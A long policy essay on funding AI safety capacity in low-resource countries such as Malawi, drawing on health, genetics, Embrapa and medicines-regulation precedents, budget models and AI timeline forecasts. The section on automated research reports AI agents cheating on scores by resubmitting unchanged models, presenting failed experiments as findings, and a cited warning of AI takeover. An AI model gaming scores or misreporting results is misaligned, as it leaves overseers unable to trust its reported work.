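AI safety programmes in low-resource countries are too new to show what their graduates do ten years later. Funders of medicine, genetics and farming have had to choose for decades between building a whole system and paying for one urgent task, so their programmes have a longer record. Most of that record is programmes' counts of their own students and papers. The main exception is a study of farming research in Brazil, in which economists compared places where the research was likely to be useful with places where it was not.

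### One disease or the whole health system

In public health, a vertical programme has its own money, staff and targets for one or a few diseases. A horizontal programme strengthens services that any patient may need, for example by training nurses or repairing clinics. Targeted funding for AI safety resembles a vertical programme, and broad capacity funding resembles a horizontal one.

Vertical programmes grew quickly after 2000, when donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the American AIDS programme PEPFAR. Critics worried that these programmes would draw staff and attention away from weak health systems. *Re-thinking global health sector efforts for HIV and tuberculosis epidemic control* describes an effort launched by the World Health Organization (WHO) to "maximize positive synergies" between the programmes and health systems. The WHO-led group published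 its assessment in *The Lancet* in 2009, using existing data and 15 new studies. It found both benefits and harms, and observed that the debate had relied mostly on speculation and anecdote.

The benefits included a rapid expansion of HIV treatment and fewer deaths. *Delivering HIV services in partnership*, a study of a South African programme, also reports better laboratories, training for local health workers and, in some countries, better primary care. *National and subnational HIV/AIDS coordination* drew on almost 400 interviews held in seven countries between 2006 and 2008. It found that the large HIV donors had increased political commitment and transparency, but that some donors bypassed the committees meant to coordinate the work.

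A campaign in Mali shows how this harm can happen. Cavalli, Bamba and colleagues (2010), in *Interactions between Global Health Initiatives and Country Health Systems*, observed 16 rural health centres during a campaign to distribute preventive drugs for five tropical diseases. Nurses left their posts to work on the campaign, and most centres reduced or stopped routine care. Only two maintained normal services, and both had qualified, stable and motivated staff. The study had no comparison district, but the researchers could observe directly that nurses were absent.

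The Malian result suggests that a targeted grant does the least damage where an institution has staff to spare. A computer science department with 30 lecturers can lend one to a safety project for a year, but a department with four may have to cancel a course to do the same.

The best-known compromise between vertical and horizontal programmes is the diagonal approach. A funder chooses a few priority diseases and uses the work on them to improve services that other patients need too. For example, an HIV programme that needs a laboratory might equip the one at the district hospital, which also tests for tuberculosis, instead of building its own. *Re-thinking global health sector efforts* describes a similar proposal to bring the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi into a single fund that would tackle both priority diseases and bottlenecks in health systems. The two still operate separately.

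A diagonal grant for AI safety might pay a university to host the five-person group. The group would test models, but its engineers would also teach a course, and students could use its GPUs between tests. The African Hub at the University of Cape Town comes close to this arrangement.

Unlike safety programmes, however, HIV programmes had effective drugs and could count the patients who took them. A safety funder can count evaluations but not the harm they prevent, so a strict numerical target might produce many unnecessary tests. The success of vertical HIV programmes is therefore weak evidence that a vertical safety programme would succeed, but the risk of taking staff from other work seems to apply equally to both.

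### Four research programmes

Research funders have mixed broad and targeted money in several ways. The table compares four large programmes.

| Programme | What it paid for | Money | Period | Comparison group in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3Africa | African-led genetics research, with the laboratories and training it needed | $176 million | About ten years | None |
| DELTAS Africa, first phase | Training under 11 African-led health research teams | £60 million | 2015–2022 | None |
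| African Centres of Excellence | Postgraduate education and research at selected universities | $178 million planned for one of several projects | Since 2014 | None |
| Embrapa | Farming research suited to Brazil's conditions | $1.15 billion in 2010 alone | Since 1973 | Places with different soils, climate and terrain |

H3Africa, short for Human Heredity and Health in Africa, began with a request from African scientists. According to the Fogarty International Center, part of the NIH, members of the African Society of Human Genetics asked the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, to support research into the genetic causes of diseases in their region.

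The subject was narrow, but studying it required places to store blood samples, laboratories to process them and people who could analyse the data, so the programme paid for all three. H3Africa reports 51 projects in 30 countries, 467 trainees, 703 publications and more than 118,000 research participants. In 2017 the NIH also began funding graduate courses in bioinformatics, the use of computing to study biological data, at five African universities. Over seven years these courses enrolled more than 270 people, of whom more than 110 earned master's degrees and more than 20 earned doctorates.

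This targeted programme built general skills because its own research required them. Someone who has learned to write software and handle large datasets for genetics could learn to test AI models fairly quickly. A safety programme might also build general skills if it set a research question that local people had to learn new skills to answer.

The totals don't measure H3Africa's effect, because some trainees would have found another course and some papers would have appeared anyway. The budget comes to about $377,000 per trainee, but that money also paid for the research. The totals stop at the end of the programme, so they don't show how many of its laboratories later found other support.

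H3Africa also spent far more, an average of about $17.6 million a year, which is roughly 70 times the combined value of AI Safety South Africa's two main grants. It could afford to build whatever its projects lacked, whereas a safety project with a small grant has to use the laboratories, administrators and internet connections that already exist.

DELTAS Africa gave its teams more choice of subject. It funded 11 groups, led by people based in Africa, to work on malaria, mental health, biostatistics and other health topics. The African Academy of Sciences put the budget at £60 million over an initial five years, or about £1.1 million a year for each team. The funders chose particular teams, as in targeted funding, but their main aim was to train people, as in broad funding.

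The Science for Africa Foundation (2023) reports that the first phase trained 2,011 people, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, and produced 1,451 papers. It also reports that one team advised WHO on a plan to eliminate rabies and another created an affordable test for HIV drug resistance in Botswana. The teams won 558 new grants worth $276 million, almost three times the original budget. If a safety grant attracted other donors on that scale, a funder could start an organisation and expect others to keep it going.

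However, Wellcome's *Grants awarded* describes the recipients as "leading African researchers", and leading researchers tend to win grants with or without DELTAS. A fairer estimate of the programme's effect would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed selection. The African Academy of Sciences arranged for a separate team to study which ways of training researchers worked best. That study could help a funder design a better programme, but would not necessarily show what the whole programme had added.

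African health researchers can also apply to several large foreign funders. A successful AI safety team in Lilongwe would have far fewer funders to apply to, so it could not count on multiplying its first grant in the same way.

The donors to DELTAS stayed, and many of its teams continued into a second phase with money from Wellcome and the British government, so the programme provides no evidence about what happens when donors leave. UKRI (2025) reports on a different partnership, between British funders and African research universities. Britain's 2021 aid cuts and the Covid-19 pandemic delayed several of its 17 projects, and five did not finish until early 2024. University researchers often still have a salary during such a delay, but staff at an independent safety group with one grant usually do not.

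### Paying universities for results

The World Bank's African Centres of Excellence programme funded universities and tied much of the money to results. Governments and universities agreed on targets, and a centre received this money once it proved it had met them. In the programme's later stage, the results included student numbers, internships and publications, according to the Association of African Universities' *A Results-Based Approach to Higher Education Transformation*.

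The World Bank's *Building Centers of Excellence in Africa to Address Regional Development Challenges* (2020) reports that the programme supported more than 14,000 master's and doctoral students between 2014 and 2020, about seven times as many as DELTAS trained. The programme is the closest parallel to offering machine-learning degrees on a large scale. The Bank's completion report on the first project, *Western Africa* (2021), rated the outcome satisfactory. It concluded that payment for results can be a powerful incentive if donors use it appropriately, and that a centre needs strong commitment from its university.

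An independent evaluation of the later stage was also favourable. The Association of African Universities reported in 2023 that the project was on track to exceed its objectives despite the pandemic. But such judgements compare a project with its own targets. A university that was already expanding might have met those targets without the money, and there was no comparison group of similar universities outside the programme to test this.

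Payment for results would be riskier in AI safety because it is harder to confirm that a safety paper was worth writing than that a student has graduated. If a funder paid for every safety paper, researchers could relabel work they would have done anyway. It would be better to pay for an evaluation only after an outside team had repeated it and agreed with the interpretation, even though each result would cost more.

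The programme's regional design is easier to copy. *Western Africa* (2021), a review by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, records that The Gambia received money to buy services from the centres for its students and lecturers. A small country could therefore use a neighbour's expertise without opening its own centre. Similarly, a funder in Malawi could pay for ten places on an evaluation course in Cape Town or Nairobi, if a university there offered one, before deciding whether Malawi needed its own degree.

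The later stage was due to close in June 2025. That April, vice-chancellors met to discuss how to sustain the centres without foreign partners, which the Association of African Universities' *Championing Sustainability and Institutional Transformation in African Universities* calls one of the most urgent questions they faced. Two months is a short time to replace a major funder. A university is safer than a new charity because it can keep its lecturers and buildings after a grant ends, but it may not have enough money for fieldwork or new equipment.

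### Embrapa

Embrapa, Brazil's public agricultural research corporation, provides the strongest evidence that research can pay for itself in a developing country. Brazil founded it in 1973, when foreign crop varieties often did badly on the country's acidic soils and unirrigated farms. Its planners thought Brazilian research was concentrated in too few places, and that the country had too few trained agricultural scientists and too few attractive careers for them.

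Embrapa opened laboratories across Brazil and trained scientists to work in them. By 2010 it employed 2,300 agricultural scientists, nearly half the national total. Managers encouraged research on farmers' problems and discouraged work driven mainly by curiosity. Embrapa therefore trained people on the scale of a broad programme, but, as in targeted funding, it also had a particular mission and gave those people jobs.

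*Public R&D Meets Economic Development* (Akerman, Moscona and colleagues, 2026) estimates Embrapa's effect using a measure of how closely each district's climate, soil and terrain resembled those around each laboratory. Research on acidic soil, for example, should be useful to other farmers with acidic soil, even a thousand kilometres away. Simply comparing districts with and without a laboratory could mislead, because Embrapa did not choose its sites at random.

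They defined a district's exposure to Embrapa in a given year as its similarity to the best-matching laboratory open by then:

Eₘₜ = max sₘ꜀, over all centres c that had opened by year t

Here Eₘₜ is the exposure of district m in year t, and sₘ꜀ is the similarity between the district and centre c. Suppose the existing centre most similar to a district has a similarity of 0.4, and then a distant centre opens with a similarity of 0.8. The district's exposure doubles although nothing has changed nearby. If its farm productivity then grows faster than in districts whose exposure stayed the same, the new research is a likely cause.

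Akerman and colleagues found this pattern in farm censuses from 1960 to 2017. The effect remained when they accounted for distance from the laboratories, and productivity had not started to rise before exposure did. The gains appeared only in the crops that Embrapa studied. The economists also tried other plausible orders in which Embrapa could have opened its centres, and fewer than 1% produced an effect as large as the real one. If an unrelated boom in remote farming areas had caused the gains, at least one of these tests would probably have revealed it.

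They then used a model to estimate the national effect from the local differences. They estimated that Embrapa raised Brazil's agricultural productivity by 110%, with benefits 17 times the cost. The costs include failed projects, such as a long effort to improve cassava that had not produced any commercial varieties. The national estimates are less certain than the local comparisons because they depend on the model's assumptions, but even a quarter of the estimated benefits would exceed the costs.

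Akerman and colleagues studied the careers of more than 35,000 researchers and found that scientists became more productive when they worked at Embrapa. The gain was larger in remote areas, where it more than offset the disadvantage of the location. When Embrapa opened a centre for a particular crop or region, scientists outside Embrapa also began to publish more on that subject. For a safety funder, this is evidence that a targeted institution need not take researchers away from everyone else, at least if it can train more of them.

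The returns also depended on having laboratories in many different environments. In the model, spending the entire budget on one centre in Rio de Janeiro would have lost more than two-thirds of the benefits. The remaining benefit would have been less than five times the cost, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no benefit. The economists call the problem technology mismatch, where a technology designed for one place works badly in another. Sharma and Munga describe the same problem with Brazil's savannah methods in Africa.

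By analogy, an American safety test may work badly in a Malawian clinic, and a single global centre may miss failures in languages its staff do not speak. But a farmer can see whether a new soybean grows and has good reason to buy it, whereas few people can tell whether a model evaluation was competent, and there may be nobody willing to pay for it. Embrapa's success is therefore stronger evidence for local research than for local auditing.

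Even among farmers, the benefits were uneven. The US agriculture department's Economic Research Service found that the most efficient Brazilian farms adopted new methods fastest, which widened their lead over average farms. Akerman and colleagues found no evidence that land had become more unequally distributed. Both results can be right, because a farm can produce more from the same inputs without owning more land. An AI safety test might similarly reach a large private hospital long before a rural clinic.

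Embrapa also had a committed government behind it. Its 2010 budget was roughly 13 times what Brazil had spent on public farm research when Embrapa began, and the question of when a foreign donor should leave did not arise. Brazil is also near the income level at which Goni Pacchioni and Maloney estimate that returns to research are highest, while Malawi is far below it. Embrapa is therefore good evidence for a national AI evaluation institute in Brazil or India, but much weaker evidence for one in Malawi.

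### What medicines regulators do

Auditing an AI system is more like approving a medicine than breeding a soybean, because an outside body judges a product that someone else wants to sell. WHO has helped countries build medicines regulators since 1996, so there is an unusually long record of this work.

WHO uses its Global Benchmarking Tool to rate regulators at a maturity level from 1 to 4. Assessors look at whether a regulator can approve and license products, inspect factories, run laboratory tests, oversee clinical trials, check products on the market and monitor side effects. A level 1 regulator has only some parts of a system, and a level 2 regulator is still developing. According to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'*, level 3 means the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated, and level 4 adds a focus on continuous improvement.

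The assessment leads to a plan for fixing the gaps, and WHO and other donors use that plan to decide what to fund. A regulator with good chemists but no factory inspectors can then ask for inspectors. An AI safety funder could copy this approach at little cost. It could ask a country's universities, data protection authority and safety groups to repeat a published evaluation, then pay for whatever they lacked to complete it.

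Regulators have improved, but slowly. WHO (2025) reports that the number of regulators at level 3 in its African Region rose from two in 2018 to seven in 2025. In 2026, Mozambique's regulator became the tenth on the continent to reach that level, thirty years after the training programme began. Worldwide, WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) counts 62 countries, about a third of WHO's members, that have reached at least level 3 or are on WHO's full or provisional lists of trusted regulators.

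These figures have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of WHO's help from that of economic growth or a government's own efforts. WHO also trains some of the regulators it later grades. Still, the assessments are more informative than a count of training courses, because they measure whether an institution can do its job.

Countries have been able to make competent decisions before their own regulators reached level 3. Under a system called reliance, a regulator uses another authority's assessment but makes the final decision itself. WHO introduced its main procedure for this in 2013. WHO or a trusted regulator examines the product and shares information with the countries that want to approve it. Those countries can then check that the product is suitable without repeating all the work.

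By the end of 2025, countries had used the procedure for 1,712 registrations. In November 2025, Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days of review. Zimbabwe took 18 working days, and Malawi also approved the drug by an accelerated route that year. Neither Zambia nor Malawi is among the ten African countries at level 3. Lenacapavir was an international priority, so most products probably take longer, but the case shows that a small regulator can decide quickly with good outside help.

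Countries also share assessment work. Southern African regulators have jointly recommended 211 products since 2013, and East African regulators have recommended 158 since 2015. Each national authority still decides whether to register a recommended product.

Reliance is less useful after a medicine goes on sale, because another country's assessment can show how a drug performed in trials, but only local doctors and pharmacists can report what happened to their own patients. Only 25 countries in the African Region regularly check all kinds of medical products on the market. In 2025 the region supplied about 82,000 of the 3.2 million reports of side effects in WHO's global database, or 2.6%, although it has roughly 15% of the world's people. The low share probably reflects missed problems more than safer medicines.

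After donors reduced aid in 2025, WHO reorganised and the department that runs the system lost 35 experienced staff. Countries still completed 198 registrations through the shared procedures that year, but the cuts show that even countries with their own regulators can depend on a central body whose budget they do not control.

### Whether countries could rely on foreign AI evaluations

A Malawian regulator could in principle rely on a British evaluation of an AI model, as it relied on outside assessments of lenacapavir. This would work very well for tests of some frontier risks. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends little on where that person lives. Malawi would struggle to assemble the biologists and secure model access for its own test, and repeating the work there would waste the time of scarce specialists.

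Other results would transfer poorly between countries. Unlike a drug, a model may work differently because a patient speaks Chichewa. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed the failures that the Kenyan team found in Kiswahili. Even in the same language, foreign results may be misleading if they describe a different use. A model that gives harmless answers in a general chat could still prioritise the wrong patient in a crowded clinic.

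A regulator also has to know that it is dealing with the same product. Medicine manufacturers must seek approval for certain changes after a drug goes on sale. In WHO's pilots, reliance let regulators approve most of these changes within six months, compared with several years by the usual route. Six months would be much too slow for many AI models. A developer can change a model's weights, instructions or filters without changing its name, and the local company using the model may change the instructions again. For an evaluation to be useful, evaluators would have to identify the exact version they tested and specify which changes would require a new test.

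The British team would need to give Malawi's regulator its conclusion and show which languages, tasks and safeguards it had tested and where the model had failed. Some details of a dangerous-capability test should remain secret, but a hospital could not learn from a pass mark alone whether the test covered its own patients. Even with a full report, the regulator would have to judge whether the foreign results applied. WHO (2026) leaves the final responsibility with the regulator or buyer who uses its July 2026 list of trusted authorities for medical devices.

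Medicines regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to cooperate, because a company needs the regulator's approval to sell a drug legally in Malawi. An AI developer can often offer its model there online without anyone's approval. Reliance would save a regulator work, but it would not give it power over a developer. A government could create some of that power by requiring suitable test results before a public hospital or welfare office bought an AI system.

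Malawi would still need an evaluation team, but it could be much smaller than one that tried to test everything. The team could accept foreign results on biological and cyber risks after checking the model version, then concentrate on Chichewa and on systems in local use. People in Zambia and Mozambique also speak Chichewa, which is also called Nyanja, so the three countries could share language tests as southern African regulators share assessments of medicines. Each country would still have to monitor what happened when its own clinics started using the model.

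## How speed, scale and sequence change the choice

Even a small evaluation team in Malawi would need engineers, and a funder would have to decide how to divide its money between training them and paying them to test models. The best split depends on how much expertise the country already has, how large the budget is and how long the work can wait. The examples below use simple arithmetic to illustrate how these factors interact, and their numbers are invented unless a source is named.

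### Dividing a budget

Assume first that safety work needs both general expertise and money for safety, so that neither produces anything without the other. A simple formula with this property is:

output = √((G₀ + g) × s)

G₀ is the general expertise a country already has, g is new general spending, and s is safety spending. All three are in the same units. The funder has 10 units to spend, so g + s = 10.

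Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the funder should bring G₀ + g and s as close together as possible. If G₀ is 2, the two add up to 12 and each should be 6, so the funder spends 4 on general expertise and 6 on safety, and output is 6. If G₀ is 12, existing expertise exceeds the budget, so all 10 units should go to safety.

These two cases roughly resemble Malawi and India, but the best split also depends on the size of the budget. For a budget B, the best amount to spend on general capacity is (B − G₀)/2, or nothing if that is negative. A funder with one unit should spend all of it on safety even where G₀ is 2, because safety money is still scarcer there than expertise. A small foundation could be right to fund a safety group in a country where a development bank should give part of its money to universities. Where another donor, such as AI for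 Development, has already paid for researchers and GPUs, G₀ is higher and the case for safety spending is stronger.

The answer changes if one kind of spending can replace the other. General researchers might take up safety work unprompted, or a safety group might hire all its engineers abroad. Output could then be:

output = 0.5 × (G₀ + g) + s

Here, splitting the money is never better than putting it all into the more productive option. A unit of general spending produces half as much safety work as a unit of safety spending, so the funder should put everything into safety, however large G₀ is. If that ratio were above 1 instead of 0.5, everything should go to general expertise.

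| Division of 10 units | Both needed, G₀ = 2 | Both needed, G₀ = 12 | One can replace the other, G₀ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 general, 6 safety | 6 | 9.8 | 9 |
| All safety | 4.5 | 11.0 | 11 |

Neither formula fits the evidence exactly. The first gives zero output without safety spending, but Masakhane's members helped build a truthfulness test without belonging to a safety organisation. In the second, an engineer's training and an engineer's salary are interchangeable, but a new test requires both. The first is probably more accurate for designing tests, and the second for running ready-made ones.

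### The cost of waiting

Training also takes time. Suppose broad spending begins to produce safety work after eight years and targeted spending after two. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance that it becomes too late for this work to matter, perhaps because developers have built systems that outside testers can no longer influence. The chance that the work can still matter is 0.9² = 0.81 after two years and 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 after eight. Broad spending would therefore need to produce about 1.9 times as much safety work per dollar to be equally good.

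This delay can reverse the result for a country with little expertise. With G₀ at 2, the mixed budget produced 6 units. If the safety group has to wait eight years for graduates, the expected output falls to 6 × 0.43 = 2.6. Spending everything on safety produces 4.5 units after two years, for an expected output of 3.6. The mixed budget has the higher expected output only if the opportunity closes at a rate below about 5% a year. It would do somewhat better if the group started work with the few engineers already available.

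An endowed degree programme may keep producing graduates long after a safety group has closed, an advantage of broad spending that this calculation leaves out. A group that works for three years, starting in year two, can expect about 2.2 years of work before the opportunity closes (0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66). A programme that contributes for 20 years, starting in year eight, can expect about 3.8. If both cost the same, the programme needs to produce only about 60% as much safety work per year to match the group. A funder should therefore consider how long the work will continue as well as when it will start.

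### Fast and slow forecasts

The 10% closing rate is a guess, and forecasts of AI progress do not narrow it much. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Between January and April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

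The AI Futures Project estimates in a later update that progress has been 70–90% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. One of the project's forecasters gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

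Some people expect even faster change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also reports the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much slower forecast. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the survey's panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters,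 who have strong forecasting records, give a median of 2047.

The two groups disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. An automated coder, for example, would not have to outperform lawyers or accountants. But recent experience favours those who expect faster progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

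For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the testing organisation METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A forecast for 2050 could still be right if progress slows, but this result is a reason not to plan on having decades.

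As a rough exercise, a funder could treat each milestone as the moment when the opportunity closes. The slow forecast then implies about a 20% chance of closure by 2039 (25% of 80%), or nearly 2% a year. The 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 implies around 25% a year.

| Closing rate | Chance still open after 2 years | Chance still open after 8 years | Output per dollar that broad spending needs, relative to targeted |
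|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year (slow forecast) | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.1 times |
| 10% a year (first example) | 0.81 | 0.43 | 1.9 times |
| 25% a year (fast forecast) | 0.56 | 0.10 | 5.6 times |

The last row probably overstates the urgency, because an automated coder would not by itself stop outsiders from testing models. Still, if the fast forecast is right, a new degree programme is a poor way to influence frontier AI. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it would not be ready for crucial events in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they come later. A funder who accepts both points would want some useful work within two years, from people who could continue for much longer.

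### Audits have a different deadline

These closing rates apply best to frontier risks. A lender in Blantyre may still be scoring market traders for loans in 2036, whatever AI developers have built by then, and its customers will need to know whether the scores are fair. Faster progress would probably increase the number of systems to audit. The Standard reports that AI use in Africa is expanding in healthcare, education, agriculture and financial services.

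There may therefore almost always be useful audits to do, which makes eight years of training easier to justify. In the meantime, though, unfair credit scoring could deny credit to thousands of traders. Some opportunities also pass quickly, such as adding an audit clause to a loan before the bank signs it. And the need for human auditors could end if there were a catastrophe or if AI systems learned to audit each other reliably. Still, a funder who shares Orembo's concern with systems in use has more reason to be patient than one who shares Abungu's concern with frontier models.

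### Open-weight models are close behind

Evaluators can now study fairly strong models without a developer's permission. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months, while UK AISI estimates four to seven, down from six to ten for earlier models.

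The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that the true gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

Even with a lag of eight months, a Malawian group would have plenty to study. It could download a model, examine its internals and keep the same version for years, with no credits to renew. It would also have reason to hurry, because a bank in Lilongwe may have only months to prepare between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in one that anyone can download. Epoch AI reports that a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had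 received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack. Developers can't control who uses such a model once it is available to download.

Compute is the remaining obstacle. A version of Qwen3 from July 2025, one of the open-weight models in Epoch AI's data, has 235 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 470 gigabytes, which requires at least six GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, that comes to $60 an hour, so a short study is affordable but constant testing is not. Smaller models are cheaper to run but lag further behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the frontier within a year.

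Open-weight models also make engineers who can run and modify them more valuable. But these models are less useful for checking closed ones, since a test of GLM-5.3 could miss a failure caused by the filters or training specific to the commercial chatbot on a Malawian's phone.

### Can AI agents do the research?

A country with few engineers might also use AI agents for some engineering work. The most encouraging evidence is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did safety research. Five agents at a time worked on one kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring.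 It then tried to improve the score, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between a model's original result and a perfect one the method closed. If a model improved from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, the method closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one of them reduced the total to zero.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150. Five agents could therefore work for 48 hours for less than $1,000, plus GPU costs. That is about a twentieth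 of the cost of one fellow in Cape Town.

However, the comparison favoured the agents. Humans could not see their scores and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and luck tends to inflate a best result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score. Most importantly, humans had already chosen the benchmarks, and the agents would have had nothing to improve without a test for the failure.

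The same model did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents six days, $3,000 in model credits and GPU access to answer them. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

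The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote full papers, although nine of the eleven people who gave a prediction had expected them to get stuck. Their weakness was judgement. They tried reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too early and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, a reviewer, said an agent had made "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals to the conclusion that no signal could work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

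This study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try newer models, which may do better. For now, the two studies suggest that agents can do much of the engineering when a reliable score exists, but can't replace the people who decide what to measure and whether the answer makes sense.

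Those decisions are difficult for the tests that Malawi most needs. An agent could write the software for the Chichewa phishing test in an afternoon. But if another model judged the answers, and did so as badly in Chichewa as the joint test's automated judges did in Kiswahili, the agent might spend two days improving a meaningless score. Nguyen's complaint also resembles the problem with the Robô Laura audit, where people drew a strong conclusion from very few cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice. A group with too little expertise would be especially likely to miss them.

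In the first formula, the effect of agents depends on what G₀ represents. If the country is short of people who can write code, agents might raise G₀ from 2 to 6. The best general spending would then fall from 4 to 2, leaving 8 for safety. If it is short of people who can check results, cheap agents make each of those people more valuable, because there is more work to check. That favours training in statistics and experimental design over routine programming. Agents also raise the problem of control again, because a group that relies on Claude needs an Anthropic account and money to keep using it.

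### Mixed and staged designs

The cheapest way to combine the two approaches is to add a safety module to a general course. Students who already know how to train a model could spend a few weeks repeating an evaluation, finding errors in an agent's report and testing a chatbot in their own language. The University of Cape Town's planned honours course in AI safety is a larger version. The Google-backed programme that Whitehead described could bring a module to many students because the programme starts with lecturers. But a module does not create jobs, so its effect may fade after students graduate.

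Safety posts inside universities address that problem. A funder could pay for a lecturer to spend half the week testing models and half teaching. The lecturer would add to both general expertise and safety work, and the students would have someone to work for. The African Hub in Cape Town shows that a public university can house a safety laboratory. A smaller university might manage only one post, and the funder would need the department to agree in writing not to gradually fill the lecturer's week with ordinary teaching.

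A country that cannot fill even one post could share a regional centre, which could spread the cost of scarce engineers over several countries. At the new centre in Eswatini, according to The Standard, the public standards authority provides institutional leadership, the company AICE Africa provides technical expertise and training, and universities are expected to support courses and applied research. The centre's laboratory is still only proposed, and a centre in Mbabane would need partners in Malawi to test anything in Chichewa or to obtain a lender's records.

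A staged grant is useful when the funder does not know what a country lacks. The African Centres of Excellence programme used a version of this, releasing much of its money only as universities met agreed targets. An AI safety funder could begin with a small trial and decide on the rest of the funding after seeing the results.

The first formula shows how much such a trial is worth. Suppose the funder thinks G₀ is equally likely to be 2 or 12. Without a trial, the best plan is to put about 2.3 of the 10 units into general expertise, which gives an average output of 8.12. If a trial costing half a unit reveals the true figure, the funder can divide the remaining 9.5 units correctly and average 8.21. If the trial costs a whole unit, the average falls to 7.95, which is worse than running no trial. In this example, a trial is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 7% of the budget and doesn't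 cause a long delay.

In Malawi, a trial could simply give two lecturers and a few students three months to adapt a published evaluation to Chichewa, with an AI agent to help write the code and an experienced evaluator abroad to check the report. If they could not run the test or explain its results, the next grant should pay for teaching. If they did it well but had to go back to other jobs, the grant should pay their salaries.
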